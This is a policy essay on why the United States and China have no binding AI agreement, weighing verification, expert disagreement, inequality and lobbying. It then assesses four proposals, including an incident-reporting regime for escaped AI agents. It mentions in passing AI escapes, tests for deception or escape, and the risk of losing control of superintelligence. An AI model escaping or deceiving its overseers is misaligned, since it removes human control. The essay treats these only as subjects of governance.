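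The lack of tested verification methods is a good reason not to sign a strict limit on training, since neither side could be confident of catching the other cheating. It explains less well why there is no agreement at all. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the first American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms relied on satellites and probably spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that verification was likely feasible even at short notice, with substantial political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. Governments have not yet negotiated seriously enough for verification to have been the obstacle.

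### Whether the researchers' split caused the impasse

Disagreement among experts does not seem to be the main obstacle. Western and Chinese scientists agreed on red lines in 2024, and the 2025 call for global red lines covered the concerns of both research traditions, but neither has led to rules. At Bletchley Park, the governments themselves accepted that a catastrophe was possible but left each country to decide what to do.

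Warnings from inside the industry have had no more effect. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, VOA reported.

However, politicians and companies have used disagreement to resist rules. Opponents of SB 1047 could cite Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li against Geoffrey Hinton. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. Both cases relied on disagreement about how dangerous or well understood AI is, rather than on the quarrel between ethics and safety researchers. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wanted binding rules too, so their work offers little support to a government that wants none.

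Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that when the two fields ignore each other, consensus on governance priorities becomes harder to reach. That is plausible, and the split may have helped the summits move from catastrophic risk to jobs and access without properly addressing both. But the European Union passed binding rules with support from both rights groups and safety groups. Delegates at the first meeting of the AI safety institutes' network also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Institutions founded because of frontier risk could evidently work on present harms too.

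The forecasts also affect how leaders see the payoffs. A president who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent will assign racing alone a payoff of 4, while one who puts it at 20 percent may assign it a payoff of 2. Uncertainty about the size of the danger contributed more to the impasse than the division between ethics and safety researchers, which probably had little effect.

### Unequal membership and benefits

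Many governments have had little part in writing the rules and expect little from them. At a Brookings (2025) webinar, Chinasa Okolo said that discussion of AI safety often favours Western perspectives and puts technical risk ahead of wider harms to society. Some verification methods would make this inequality worse. Whoever could disable chips remotely would have power over every country that imports them, and only a few countries are major chip producers. Researchers have also described a "Compute Desert" of countries that have hardly any prospect of influencing AI by regulating computing power.

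China has taken up this grievance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His open-source proposals to the BRICS countries would burden China less than limits on its own laboratories, and they are more immediately useful to a poor country than a rule about frontier testing.

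Yet inequality has not prevented earlier treaties. The nuclear non-proliferation treaties openly let five states keep weapons that they forbid to others, and all but ten states have still promised to do without them, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The excluded countries also cannot veto a pact between the United States and China, the two leading powers. Their position helps explain why a global text is hard to write, but not why those two powers have no binding agreement with each other.

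### Reversals at home and company influence

Governments have also changed their minds. The United States repealed its reporting requirement, Britain put off its promised law, and the EU postponed part of its AI Act. At their 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety", as Lawfare pointed out. Governments that expect their partners to reverse course again have less reason to accept limits themselves.

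President Biden supported the summits and shared many of the safety researchers' concerns, but there was no binding agreement by the time he left office in January 2025. His officials held one formal session on AI with China, while Trump's government agreed in writing to a regular dialogue. The change of president weakened existing cooperation and made American promises less credible, but no treaty had been close to succeeding.

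Companies influence these decisions through lobbying and their control of information. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists in Washington had argued that strict safety rules would cause America to lose its lead to China. Senior members of both parties later opposed prominent safety proposals, sometimes for the same reason. This doesn't prove that the lobbyists persuaded them, since they could have reached that view independently.

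There is considerable evidence against this. European legislators kept binding rules for models despite opposition from large companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for more international cooperation than the American government would accept. The Chinese state has great power over its companies but has not required tests for deception or escape.

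The American companies may sincerely want common rules but still prefer that their own government write them. Sam Altman has called for a standards forum led by the United States, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported an American standards body, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The same article describes competing European, American and Japanese-led efforts to set standards or test models.

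### How much each cause explains

An American government that rejects international control in principle would refuse to sign even if inspection tools were perfect and the two research traditions had settled their dispute. Generous aid to poorer countries would bring in more members, but not the United States, the most important one. Even if a president wanted a treaty, the Senate could block it, and China would still want an end to the chip controls.

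Rivalry and the American refusal are therefore the main reasons there is no binding agreement, at least on limits to training. Rivalry matters less for less demanding duties, such as reporting escapes, where the obstacles are Washington's objection to international rules, weak domestic reporting laws and, probably, companies' wish to keep control of damaging information.

This ranking is a judgement about a single history in which the causes affect one another. Companies use the rivalry as an argument, and the lack of good inspection makes the rivalry worse. The ranking could also change, because verification would quickly become the main problem if both governments wanted strict limits.

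### Four proposals

The most ambitious proposals would create an international agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises Belfield's plan, which would model the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency and add a treaty on advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training while letting existing services continue. The treaty's technical body could restrict the connections between chips or their speed, so that the chips could run models but not train a large new one. Such an agency would address the danger most directly, but it would also need the most intrusive inspections and the largest policy changes in Washington and Beijing. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades.

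In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would inspect governments instead of laboratories. It would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Members could refuse to trade in AI products or chips with uncertified countries. Aviation has a partly similar system, in which international auditors check how well each state supervises its airlines. The plan respects national law and gives outsiders a reason to join. But the two countries with the strongest laboratories are also the hardest to shut out of trade, and either could start a rival scheme.

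Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, in which states would agree now on what to do if a danger became clear. Development would continue below a compute threshold. Auditors would examine models above it and could order a pause if they found an unacceptable risk. This suits governments that disagree about how likely such a finding is, because sceptics expect that it will never happen. But sceptics would still have to accept the auditors' verdict if it did. The parties would also have to define in advance what counts as an unacceptable risk. Ministers promised such thresholds in Seoul but never defined them.

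A narrow incident regime would require the least of states. They would oblige their developers to report escapes and serious attacks, and would promise to warn any country affected. A good precedent is the binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. In the game, states would be less tempted to cheat because giving a warning would do little to reduce a country's lead. The regime would not prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and a government might hide an embarrassing accident. But it could make use of the US–China channel obligatory and extend it to other countries. Of the four, it has by far the best chance of being agreed while the present governments are in office.

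### The case against a global agreement

Some critics think an agreement is unnecessary because few countries have frontier developers, and those countries can regulate them. A group of allies might do better than countries acting alone. O'Keefe (2024) argues in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies should use their lead to make AI safe and spread its benefits, as President Eisenhower proposed for nuclear energy in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Such a group would be quicker to form than a treaty with 193 members and might later admit others. However, it could not restrain a Chinese laboratory, and American AI agents have already caused trouble in Europe, where US law offers little protection.

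Others fear for national security, because joint work on safety might give a rival useful knowledge, and a country that kept its promises could fall behind one that cheated. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) replies that the risk depends on the area of cooperation. An agreed form for reporting accidents reveals much less than a shared method for improving models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that verification and enforcement can reduce the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. Verification depends on inspections, however, and these are not yet good enough for large training runs.

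A compute threshold written into a treaty could also stay in force after it became outdated, because many states would have to agree to change it. Putting the threshold in a technical annex would make it easier to amend, but a government might reasonably hesitate to sign a treaty that others could later change.

The most serious objection is that a body with the power to see what every large data centre is doing could leak secrets, protect established companies from competition or help an authoritarian government suppress research. Baker and colleagues acknowledge these dangers and would limit inspection to projects that use thousands of chips for months, keep the data confidential, and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Most researchers and small companies would not be inspected, but the safeguards would also make the agency slower in an emergency. The objection is weak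 against a duty to report an escaped agent, though it is strong against remote off-switches controlled by one country.
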